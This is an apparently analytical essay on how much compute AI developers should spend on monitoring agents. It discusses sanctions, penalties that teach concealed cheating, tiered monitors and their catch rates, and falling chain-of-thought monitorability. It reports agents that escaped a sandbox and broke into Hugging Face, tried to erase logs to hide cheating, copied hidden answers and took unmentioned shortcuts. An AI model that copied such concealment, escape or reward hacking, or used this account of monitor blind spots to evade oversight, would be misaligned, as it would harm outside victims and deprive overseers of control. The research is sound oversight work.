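The variation between workplaces is probably more useful to a developer than the averages. Firms in the same industry use very different numbers of supervisors, partly because they can rely on different substitutes, such as recorders or good pay. Developers have equivalents of the recorder, but AI workers have no wage to lose. Human supervision works partly through the threat of dismissal, so a developer that copied a human supervision share would be copying an amount chosen by firms that could use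 that threat.

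## Can punishment replace detection when the worker is an AI?

The evidence so far suggests that punishment can replace little of the detection an AI workforce needs. Becker's case for rare detection and severe punishment assumes that wrongdoers expect a sanction and would rather avoid it. Companies that own AI agents fit that description, but there is little evidence that the agents do. Developers can also penalise misconduct during training, which changes a model's behaviour whether or not it fears anything. However, this works reliably only if detection is already good. Most of the value of monitoring must therefore come from stopping harm in progress and finding faults that a developer can fix in every copy of a model.

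### What could serve as a sanction

A developer can give misconduct a lower reward in training, retrain a finished model, withdraw it from use, or take away permissions such as internet access. A court can make the agent's owner pay for the damage.

| Sanction | Does the wrongdoer expect it? | Does the wrongdoer mind it? | What it does in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reward in training | Not required | Not required | Makes the behaviour rarer in later versions |
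| Retraining | Perhaps, if the agent knows about it | Unclear | Changes every copy |
| Withdrawal | Perhaps, if the agent knows about it | Unclear | Stops every copy |
| Loss of permissions | If its instructions mention it | If its task needs them | Limits the damage it can do |
| Liability for the owner | Yes | Yes | Compensates the victim |

"Reward" is a misleading word here, because in reinforcement learning it is a number the training process uses to adjust the model's weights, not something the agent can save or spend. If a model gets a low score when it deletes a failing test, later versions will delete tests less often. This is more like breeding dogs that don't bite than fining people, and it works whether or not the model expects a low score.

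Withdrawing a model from use is about the most severe thing a developer can do to it. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the research models behind the Hugging Face attack and locked away their weights. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. This prevented those models from doing more harm, but it is no evidence that the prospect of withdrawal would deter another model.

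Of the possible sanctions, an agent has the clearest reason to avoid losing permissions, since it may need them to finish its task. But that threat is a weak deterrent for an agent that can't finish the task by permitted means. Some of the ExploitGym agents expected a check on their work and responded by trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the scoring system wouldn't detect the cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

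Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that the penalties the law uses on human agents are very hard to apply to AI agents. AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. Many are also unaffected by shame or a bad reputation. Ending an agent's authority may be too expensive if it does important work, and some agents may be able to resist a shutdown.

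A developer could try to build agents that care about money or freedom, but Kolt thinks that might backfire. An agent with its own money to protect has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off. When the law fines a corporation, which has no feelings either, its shareholders and managers feel the loss, but if an AI agent were fined, only its owner would.

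Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often do harm through incompetence. That is a good point about errors but a weaker one about misconduct, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were very competent.

### A simulated town where sanctions failed

*Guardrails Between Agents* tested sanctions on AI agents. Ten agents running the same Grok model lived in a simulated town. Once per simulated hour, each could move, talk, work, vote or commit one of four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft or arson. In the fullest test of deterrence, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town. In five runs, a valid report led to a sanction about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime, which is 30% of the time for a punch and 21% for a theft. In another five runs, a signed record of every action made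 proof certain.

Over the ten runs, the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, named Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which usually meant its next turn. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after all but eight of the sanctions, and seven of those eight came just before the run ended.

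This result depended heavily on the character the researchers had given Anchor. Its profile, taken from an earlier simulation, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and a mention of "physical confrontations". In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a setback. A sanction took away some of its points but did not change these instructions.

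The sanctions were also too small to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so *Guardrails Between Agents* puts the expected loss at about 69 points when proof was certain and 34 when it wasn't. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38% of cases when proof was certain, or 78% when it wasn't. The experiment therefore can't show that an agent like Anchor would ignore a sanction that outweighed the gain, although Anchor's reasoning suggests that it might.

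The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. They committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. In an earlier set of runs, where agents could report crimes only at the police station, they committed 39 crimes without sanctions, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. Total crime still rose, because Anchor committed more. These are small numbers from five runs of each kind, with a single model. The researchers also told the agents how likely proof was, so the statement might have deterred them without any actual sanctions. If this holds for other models, a truthful sentence about monitoring in an agent's instructions would be a deterrent that takes very little effort to add.

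Instructions can have large effects. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's control program and standing instructions. OpenAI changed both together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Making the owner pay

Whoever ran Anchor could have rewritten its profile in a few minutes, which is a reason to impose sanctions on owners. They can change an agent's instructions, retrain it, restrict it or monitor it more, whichever is cheapest. Owners also expect lawsuits and dislike losing money. Kolt cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that the producers of AI systems may also be highly sensitive to reputational damage.

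Liability gives the owner a reason to pay for monitoring agents, but the monitoring is still needed. In the earlier hypothetical spending example, a developer that had to bear the full $500 million of expected harm, instead of $50 million, would choose twice as much overhead without a regulator having to set a percentage.

Punishment can replace detection only if somebody outside the company can trace the harm to its source. If victims can trace only a quarter of incidents, the right damages for a traced incident that did $500 million of harm are $2 billion, which would bankrupt many companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. A smaller victim might never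 discover whose agents had got in.

Badly designed liability could even reduce monitoring. If a company pays only for misconduct that is discovered, each monitor it adds may produce evidence against it. Courts could correct this by awarding larger damages against companies that failed to monitor and smaller ones against companies that found and disclosed the misconduct themselves.

### Penalties that teach concealment

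Lowering an agent's reward in training can penalise only the behaviour that the training process detects, though it seems to avoid the problem of agents that don't fear punishment. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of reinforcement learning to work out when a penalty stops cheating and when it only hides it.

In Hochberg's main example, 30% of tasks are impossible to complete honestly. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and honest work on a solvable task subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. Cheating subtracts 0.01, and concealing it subtracts another 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. The only penalty for detected cheating is losing the reward. The expected payoff of concealed cheating is therefore 1 − 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.87.

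| Action | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Without a penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. Adding one makes honest work the best choice on solvable tasks, but on impossible tasks the best choice becomes concealed cheating, which training gradually makes the usual behaviour. The share of attempts the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, even though the agent still cheats on every impossible task. If the agent can't tell which tasks are impossible, it will cheat and conceal it whenever it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the task has no solution.

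To make giving up pay better than concealed cheating in this example, the monitor would have to detect more than 97% of concealed cheating. Becker's alternative would be a larger penalty. Suppose anything the monitor flags also incurs a fine, measured in multiples of the reward. If d is the chance of detecting concealed cheating and f is the false alarm rate, the fine has to satisfy

fine > (0.97 − d) / (d − f)

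| Concealed cheating detected | Fine needed with no false alarms | Fine needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Punishment can replace some detection when the worker is an AI, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. If it flags 10% of each, no fine is large enough to deter cheating. The developer also can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's flags, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

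Hochberg chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has tested whether the model's conditions hold when developers train large language models. Experiments have produced mixed results, in a pattern that broadly fits the model. In one experiment that Hochberg reviews, a reasoning model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. In another, models penalised by an inaccurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of their responses, while a more accurate detector made them honest.

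Stronger penalties can also help. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models were rewarded for passing tests they could see and penalised for signs of deception in their internal activity. A model that did far better on those tests than on the full set, which included hidden tests, had probably found a way to pass without solving the problem. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 comparable runs without a penalty, but in 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. Developers should not rule out penalising cheating.

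*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so counting only the open ones would have overstated the improvement. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

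OpenAI is similarly cautious. Hochberg reports that the company leaves rewards unchanged for training attempts that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them might select for concealment, though the graders that score the tasks can still lower a reward. OpenAI has given up an easy sanction to keep its monitors useful, which is close to the opposite of Becker's advice to detect rarely and punish severely.

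A developer can avoid much of this problem by removing the gain from cheating. If it makes the test files read-only, for example, an agent gains nothing by trying to rewrite them, whether or not anyone notices. In Hochberg's example, concealed cheating would then yield −0.03, so training would not favour it. OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Fixing such flaws lowers the gain from misconduct instead of raising the expected penalty, but somebody has to find them first, which is a reason to monitor training.

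### Paying for honest reports

Self-reporting can also reduce the need for detection. Kaplow and Shavell analysed the scheme already described in 1994, in which offenders who report themselves pay slightly less than the expected fine. If nine-tenths of offenders reported themselves, investigators would need to look only for the other tenth, but they would have to look hard enough that offenders couldn't expect to gain by keeping quiet.

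Hochberg's version rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible instead of cheating on it, so it applies before the offence rather than after. The reward has to be larger than the 0.87 an agent gets from concealed cheating, which is almost as much as the reward for completing the task. If a developer used three monitors with independent blind spots, cheating would earn less, and the developer could offer a little over 0.70.

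Agents could also collect this reward by calling solvable tasks impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports. If the reward is 1 and the agent knows which tasks it can solve, checking just over 5% of reports makes honest work a better choice for the agent than a false report. This is far easier than detecting 97% of concealed cheating. The right amount of checking is harder to choose if the agent is unsure which tasks it can solve. Checking too few reports encourages it to give up on tasks it could have solved, while checking too many makes concealed cheating attractive again on tasks it is unsure about.

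The order in which a developer introduces these measures may also matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a small neural network, introducing the penalty and the reward for reports at the same time left concealed cheating in place in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reporting.

OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards might have helped in ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

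Self-reporting would save an AI developer less on monitoring than it saves the police, because the developer would still run activation probes on all the work. Most of the saving would be in investigations. Companies also need a reason to report. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks that its agents had taken over an obscure German wiki forum to use as a message board before the press revealed it. Hochberg also cites a review from 2000 that estimated that 50–96% of harmful incidents in medicine went unreported.

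### What detection is worth without deterrence

If sanctions deter nobody, detection can still prevent harm in two ways. Interception stops an agent before it does all the damage it otherwise would. Correction uses what the developer learns from one case to prevent others.

OpenAI tested interception by running its new monitoring system on the records of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into an outside company. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to pause the run, they would still have stopped it more than a day before the break-in. In the actual incident, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came about six days after the agents last had access to Hugging Face's systems.

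The replay is good evidence that earlier detection was possible, but OpenAI ran it already knowing what the attack looked like. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, including the June alert after which staff let the evaluation continue.

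The value of interception depends on how much harm is still to come when somebody acts. Suppose an attack does its damage evenly over 30 hours. Stopping it after one hour prevents 97% of the harm, but after 24 hours only 20%. A developer might therefore prevent more harm by adding another person on call at night than by using a monitor that detects slightly more. If an agent can do all its damage in one step, such as deleting a database, even a fast alert comes too late, so the monitor has to approve the action before it takes effect.

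*Guardrails Between Agents* also tested this kind of prevention. When the system blocked every use of the crime tools before it took effect, there were no crimes in any run, whatever Anchor tried. Blocking works when a simple rule can identify the forbidden action, as in the town, where the punching tool did nothing else. It is harder when the same command could be authorised work in one task and an attack in another.

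Correction can be worth a lot even when the detection probability is low. If an employer catches one dishonest employee, the others carry on as before. But copies of a model share the same weights, so one detected case can lead to a change in all of them. Suppose monitors have a 1% chance of noticing each act of a certain kind of misconduct. After 300 such acts, there is a 95% chance that they have noticed at least one:

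1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With a 10% detection probability, it takes only 29 acts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that each act is detected independently. In practice, copies of one model may all behave in a way that the monitor can't recognise, and thousands of acts could go unnoticed. The calculation also leaves out the harm done before the first detection. Waiting for 300 cases may be acceptable if each is a fabricated test result, but not if each is a break-in at another company.

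Fixing one fault in a model also does not remove the others. On 20 September, two months after OpenAI shut down the models behind the July attack, an agent in training got past its sandbox's network restrictions and contacted an outside service. According to Hochberg, OpenAI halted training of its strongest models in response, as it had done after the July attack.

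## How quickly do the returns to monitoring fall?

If sanctions do little to restrain agents, the case for a bigger monitoring budget depends on how much harm each extra unit of compute would prevent. There is little public evidence on this. The most useful figures come from three monitors that OpenAI tested on recorded incidents, and they suggest that detection rises steeply with spending up to a point and much more slowly after it. When the stakes are high, the best monitoring budget depends mostly on how much detection improves beyond that point, where there is little data.

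### Three monitors of different strength

In the October 2026 test, the weakest of OpenAI's three monitors caught 20.4% of the incidents, the middle one 63.4% and the strongest 79.6%. All three were GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as "a capable lower-cost option" and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient.

List prices give a rough idea of what the extra detection costs. According to *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, an online commentary, a million tokens of input cost $1 with Luna, $2.50 with Terra and $5 with Sol. Output prices are in the same proportion. If each monitor reads and writes the same number of tokens, the gains look like this:

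| Monitor | Price (Luna = 1) | Incidents caught | Extra percentage points per extra unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1 | 20.4% | 20.4 |
| Terra | 2.5 | 63.4% | 28.7 |
| Sol | 5 | 79.6% | 6.5 |

Returns rise between Luna and Terra, then fall by more than three-quarters. Suppose a developer has to choose one of these monitors to read everything, and catching an incident prevents all of its harm. Terra is worth running once the expected harm in a transcript is about 4 times what it costs Luna to read it. Sol becomes the better choice at about 15 times. Luna is never the best choice, because whenever there is enough harm for Luna to pay for itself, Terra does better still. (Luna might still be useful as the first check in a tiered system.)

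These thresholds are rough. OpenAI tuned the monitors' instructions for the strongest model, so Luna and Terra would probably have caught more with instructions tuned for them, and upgrading to Sol may be worth less than the table implies. List prices also include a profit margin, so they aren't a measure of compute. And an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, so all three monitors may do worse on misconduct that nobody has thought to look for.

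### More compute for the same monitor

A developer can also let the same monitor reason for longer, which improved detection when OpenAI had many different models monitor GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, but a developer may trust a weak, older model more than the strong new one it has to watch. Longer reasoning makes up for some of the older model's weakness. It helps more when the monitor can read the agent's written reasoning, perhaps because a monitor that sees only a list of commands soon has nothing left to analyze.

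The developer can also get more evidence by questioning the agent afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and gave monitors the reasoning behind their answers. This improved detection, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question improved it further. Monitors that saw only the answers improved less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but they are promising for a limited budget because the developer has to ask the questions only when a transcript needs a closer look.

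Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) compares more ways of using compute to monitor coding agents. Combining the verdicts of several monitors gave a clear improvement, as did fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). More elaborate methods did not beat simple groups of monitors. These included a monitor that investigates a transcript with tools, and a debate in which one monitor argues that the misconduct is serious, another argues that it isn't, and a third model judges. The results are early, and Apollo gives no detection rates, but they suggest that a monitor can use much more compute without catching more.

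### A simple model of the best overhead

A more general version of the earlier spending example shows how the best overhead depends on the stakes and on the quality of the monitors. It is still an illustration with invented inputs. Let m be the monitoring overhead and L the expected harm without monitoring, as a multiple of what the monitored compute costs. An L of 1 means that a million dollars of agent compute would do a million dollars of harm on average. Suppose monitoring prevents a fraction 1 − e^(−km) of the harm, where a larger k means that each unit of overhead prevents more. The developer wants to minimise the total of monitoring costs and remaining harm:

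m + L × e^(−km)

As before, the developer should stop where the next unit of overhead prevents just one unit of harm. That point comes when k × L × e^(−km) = 1, which gives

m = ln(kL) / k

If kL is below 1, even the first unit of monitoring uses up more than it saves, so the best overhead is zero. The earlier answer of 11.5% comes from setting k to 20 and L to 0.5.

With k = 10, the best overhead is 0 for L = 0.1, 23% for L = 1 and 46% for L = 10, and each further tenfold increase in the stakes adds 23 percentage points. A developer whose agents become ten times as dangerous should therefore add monitoring, but far less than ten times as much. A k of 10 is not absurd, since an overhead of 16% would then prevent 79.6% of the harm, and OpenAI reports an overhead of about 20%. But the 20% is for a whole monitoring system and the 79.6% is for one monitor on one set of incidents, so they can't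 be used to measure k.

The effect of better monitors is less obvious. With L fixed at 1:

| k | Best overhead | Harm prevented | Monitoring plus remaining harm, as a share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| 5 | 32% | 80% | 52% |
| 10 | 23% | 90% | 33% |
| 20 | 15% | 95% | 20% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 99% | 5.6% |

Very poor monitors aren't worth running. As monitors improve, the best overhead rises at first, then falls because the developer needs less compute to catch the same misconduct. In this model, the best overhead peaks at L/e, or 37% of the expected harm, when kL equals e (about 2.7).

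A developer with a 5% overhead might therefore have excellent monitors or might be neglecting the problem, which is a reason to ask for detection rates as well.

### Paying for a better curve

Instead of running more monitoring, a developer can raise k. One way is to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. This takes more inference compute and, in OpenAI's tests, slightly reduced ability. OpenAI calls this tradeoff the monitorability tax. To measure it, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding, and compared how easy they were to monitor at the same level of ability.

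Smaller models are probably easier to monitor because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The comparison also doesn't account for how long users wait for an answer.

The simple model roughly estimates how large a tax is worth paying. Suppose that switching to a smaller model doubles k from 10 to 20. When L is 1, the combined cost of monitoring and remaining harm falls from 33% of the compute bill to 20%, so the developer should accept a tax of up to 13% of the bill. When L is 10, it should accept up to 25%, and when L is 0.1, less than 2%. A company might therefore sensibly pay the tax for agents that can reach its internal network but not for agents that sort photographs.

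Research on monitors is another way to raise k. Apollo Research hopes to find out how to spend $10–100 million to produce "extremely good monitors for coding agents". It argues that monitoring is suited to spending on this scale because researchers can generate almost unlimited training data and train monitors in repeated contests against AI attackers, and because progress mostly means raising a score, which is the kind of research AI agents can take over earliest.

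Apollo makes its data by taking real transcripts from coding agents and inserting misconduct from a library of more than 40 kinds. To label these transcripts, it can use monitors that are told which attack was inserted, or run far more checks than would be practical in daily use. Apollo imagines that at full scale, hundreds of teams of attackers would play against hundreds of teams of defenders, and thousands of agents would do the research.

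The cost of developing a monitor, unlike the compute for running it, doesn't grow with the amount of work it examines. If a programme doubled k from 10 to 20 when L was 1, it would save 13% of the cost of the monitored compute. A $10 million programme would then pay for itself on about $77 million of monitored compute, and a $100 million programme on about $770 million. Large developers could reach those amounts much more easily than small ones, which would do better to buy a monitor.

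Apollo's agenda is a plan, so it is not evidence that $100 million would double anything. Apollo also sells a monitoring product, so it has an interest in the answer. It acknowledges that today's research agents sometimes run for more than ten hours and return "completely useless" work. A monitor trained on inserted misconduct could also do very well on the 40 known kinds but badly on a new kind. If agents change enough each year to make the monitor obsolete, the developer has only a year to recoup its investment.

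### Testing the exponential curve

The simple model's results depend on an exponential curve, which can be derived from repeated readings. Suppose a monitor's first reading catches a fraction q of the misconduct, and each further reading independently catches the same fraction of what is left. The fraction missed after n readings is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Five readings by Luna would miss 0.796⁵, or 32%, and catch 68%, which is less than the 79.6% that Sol catches in one reading for the same price.

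Readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails to detect a trick once will often fail again. Suppose that on each reading Luna has a 40.8% chance of catching any given incident in one half of the set, and no chance of catching any in the other half. One reading still catches 20.4% of all incidents on average, but five readings catch only 46%, and no number of readings can catch more than 50%. This may be why Apollo's groups of monitors include different models as well as repeated runs of the same model.

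OpenAI's three catch rates offer a crude check on the shape of the curve. If the fraction missed falls exponentially with spending, doubling the spending squares that fraction. Terra missed 36.6%, so Sol, at twice the price, should have missed 13.4%, but it missed 20.4%. A slower decline, in which the fraction missed is 1 / (1 + am) for spending m and some constant a, fits Sol better. When a is set to match Terra, this curve predicts that Sol will miss 22.4%. Both curves predict a much higher catch rate for Luna than it achieved, 33% for the exponential and 41% for the slower curve. The tuned instructions might explain some of that gap. Three models of different ability can't settle which curve is right, because buying a cleverer monitor is different from running the same one for longer.

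The choice of curve changes the best overhead very little when the stakes are low, but a great deal when they are high. This table gives the best overhead for three curves. The first two start with the same slope, and the third is the exponential capped so that monitoring can never prevent more than 80% of the harm.

| Expected harm (L) | Exponential, k = 10 | Slower decline, a = 10 | Exponential with an 80% ceiling |
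|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | 69% | 306% | 67% |

If the last cases are hard to catch even with much more effort, a developer facing very large harm should use three times as much compute on monitoring as on the work itself. The conclusion that the best overhead grows slowly with the stakes therefore depends on the exponential curve. That curve is also doubtful at high stakes because it implies that, at the best overhead, the remaining harm is always 1/k, however large L is. With k = 10 and L = 1,000, an overhead of 92% would prevent 99.99% of the harm, whereas OpenAI's best monitor missed a fifth of the incidents.

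The ceiling may be the most realistic of these. In *Expenditure on Agents*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) argues that AI agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Spending on agents therefore solves many problems cheaply, but beyond that point more spending achieves little. Cunningham is writing about agents in general and offers only brief evidence, but a monitor that is itself an AI system could easily follow the same pattern.

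Cunningham also derives a rule for any smooth curve. At the best level of spending, the ratio of spending to the value it produces equals the curve's elasticity, the percentage increase in value from a 1% increase in spending. From Terra to Sol, the price doubles and the catch rate rises by about 26%, so the elasticity is about 0.33. A developer whose best level of spending fell in that range would spend about one dollar on monitoring for every three dollars of harm prevented. If returns fell more steeply, the ratio would be lower, so a small monitoring share can be worth many times its cost.

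### When other safeguards are the better buy

A ceiling hardly changes how much a developer should spend on monitoring, as the table shows, but it greatly increases the harm that remains. With L = 10, the harm remaining at the best overhead is 10% of the cost of the compute without a ceiling and 210% with an 80% ceiling. Doubling the monitoring budget would prevent almost none of that remaining harm, because the monitor either never reads the evidence that would reveal it or can't interpret that evidence.

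The value of other safeguards changes even more. Suppose a better sandbox or more alignment training would halve the harm expected without monitoring. The developer should pay up to 7% of its compute bill for this if there is no ceiling, since good monitors would have caught most of that harm anyway, but up to 107% with the ceiling. A developer that has reached the limit of its monitors should therefore seriously consider containment and alignment, even if they seemed poor value while its monitors were still improving.

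The ceiling on the returns to monitoring probably depends on the kind of misconduct. OpenAI found most of the advanced reasoning models it tested in December 2025 fairly easy to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can recognise the reasoning behind sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. More monitoring may therefore work well against stolen passwords but poorly against sycophancy.

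In its account of its safeguards in November 2026, OpenAI says it prioritises containing models in sandboxes during research, then testing alignment and monitoring behaviour closely once staff begin to use a model. That order makes sense when a model is new, because nobody yet knows what its misconduct looks like, and a sandbox can work without anyone recognising the misconduct. But sandboxes also have limits, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from one.

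Waiting is another alternative to monitoring. With L = 10 and the 80% ceiling, a dollar of agent compute costs $3.54 once monitoring and remaining harm are included. If the work is worth $3, running the agents loses 54 cents per dollar of compute, although a company that counted only its compute bill would see a $2 profit and keep running them. If a few months of alignment research halved the expected harm, the full cost would fall to $2.47, and the same work would gain 53 cents. The developer should wait, as long as the delay costs less than the difference.

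In August, OpenAI moved a lot of compute to alignment research and to its new monitoring systems, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in remarks quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Altman also said it was "a good time to slow down." He didn't say how much compute went to either, so we can't tell what OpenAI thinks the last dollar spent on each achieves.

### The curve can get worse

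Monitors usually improve when the models they are built from improve, but the agents improve too, which can make them harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that would make a model's written reasoning less useful to monitors: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

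Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

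This is a gloomier view than OpenAI's eleven months earlier, when it examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that they did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. The findings are compatible, because OpenAI warned then that much larger runs might do so. The newer study also measured what models can do, while the older one measured how well monitors did in tests.

There is also direct evidence of a decline. Astra's system card, as quoted in the online post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has seen similar changes. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

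Developers can't easily avoid the cause, because lowering perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models reliably get better at working without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how long a task their models can do this way, as OpenAI has. That figure would help in setting a monitoring budget, because it would give a rough idea of how much misconduct an agent could plan without writing anything down.

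In the simple model, an agent that is harder to monitor means a smaller k, a lower ceiling or both. If k falls from 10 to 5 when L is 1, the best overhead rises from 23% to 32%, and the harm that gets through doubles even with the extra monitoring. If k keeps falling, the best overhead eventually drops to zero. A developer whose monitors are gradually becoming less effective should expect to increase monitoring for a while, and should prepare the sandboxes and other safeguards it will need when more monitoring no longer helps.

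The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes additional training that encourages a model to preserve information in its written reasoning about what it is going to do. The training uses no examples labelled as misconduct and no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. The researchers tried it on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, for example by training them to reason briefly, and it restored much of the monitors' lost effectiveness. It is less clear that the method would help with a model that writes little because it no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

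## How should a monitoring budget be spread?

Moving monitoring to the right place can prevent as much harm as adding a lot more of it. Developers mostly do this with tiered monitoring, using a cheap check to choose which work gets the expensive ones. Problems the cheap check misses never get an expensive check, so developers also have to review a random sample of the work.

### Inspecting factories in Gujarat

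For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the frequency of inspections at a group of industrial plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Plants that got them complied with the pollution rules only slightly more than before.

This is probably because inspectors were already going to the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, half got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate comes from simulations, so it is less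 certain than the experimental result. If it is right, matching 1,000 well-chosen visits would take about 3,000 random ones, or more if each additional visit reduces pollution by less.

The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues find that better information would reduce emissions further. OpenAI's targeting was also imperfect, since the attack on Hugging Face began outside the work OpenAI considered riskiest.

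### A cheap check on everything

An AI developer can briefly check almost all of its AIs' work to decide what deserves a proper inspection, whereas a regulator can't briefly visit every factory. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces this method to a 2001 program by Viola and Jones that found objects in images. Most parts of an image don't contain the object, and a very simple test can reject most of those parts, so the program ran its slower tests only on what remained.

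In OpenAI's system, activation probes (layer 0) flag suspicious work, which then passes up through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation (layers 1 to 3) before it reaches staff. Layers 1 to 3 check the monitored agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI also passes up a random 5% of unflagged work.

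Anthropic's misuse classifiers and Google's probes for Gemini both work in two stages. A light check runs on all traffic, and a second check, which uses more compute, runs on whatever the first one flags. Both systems look for misuse by customers rather than misconduct by agents. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of one month's research, Anthropic's probes draw on the whole depth of the network and examine both the request and the answer, whereas Google's use one point in the middle and examine only the request. Google tested requests for help with hacking, a harder problem than the weapons questions Anthropic tested, and known jailbreaks still got past every method it tried more than 1% of the time.

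The saving is easy to calculate. If the second check reads only what the first one flags, then

overhead = cost of first check + fraction flagged × cost of second check

Suppose the first check costs 0.5% of the compute of the work, the second costs 20%, and the first flags 2% of runs (a run is one agent's attempt at one task). The overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.9%. Using the second check on everything would cost 22 times as much. The result depends heavily on how much the first check flags:

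| Fraction of runs flagged | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 96% | 19.7% |

When misconduct is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains misconduct and the first check flags 2% of runs, at least 199 of every 200 flagged runs are harmless. A developer could therefore cut its overhead substantially by training a probe that raises fewer false alarms but catches just as much misconduct.

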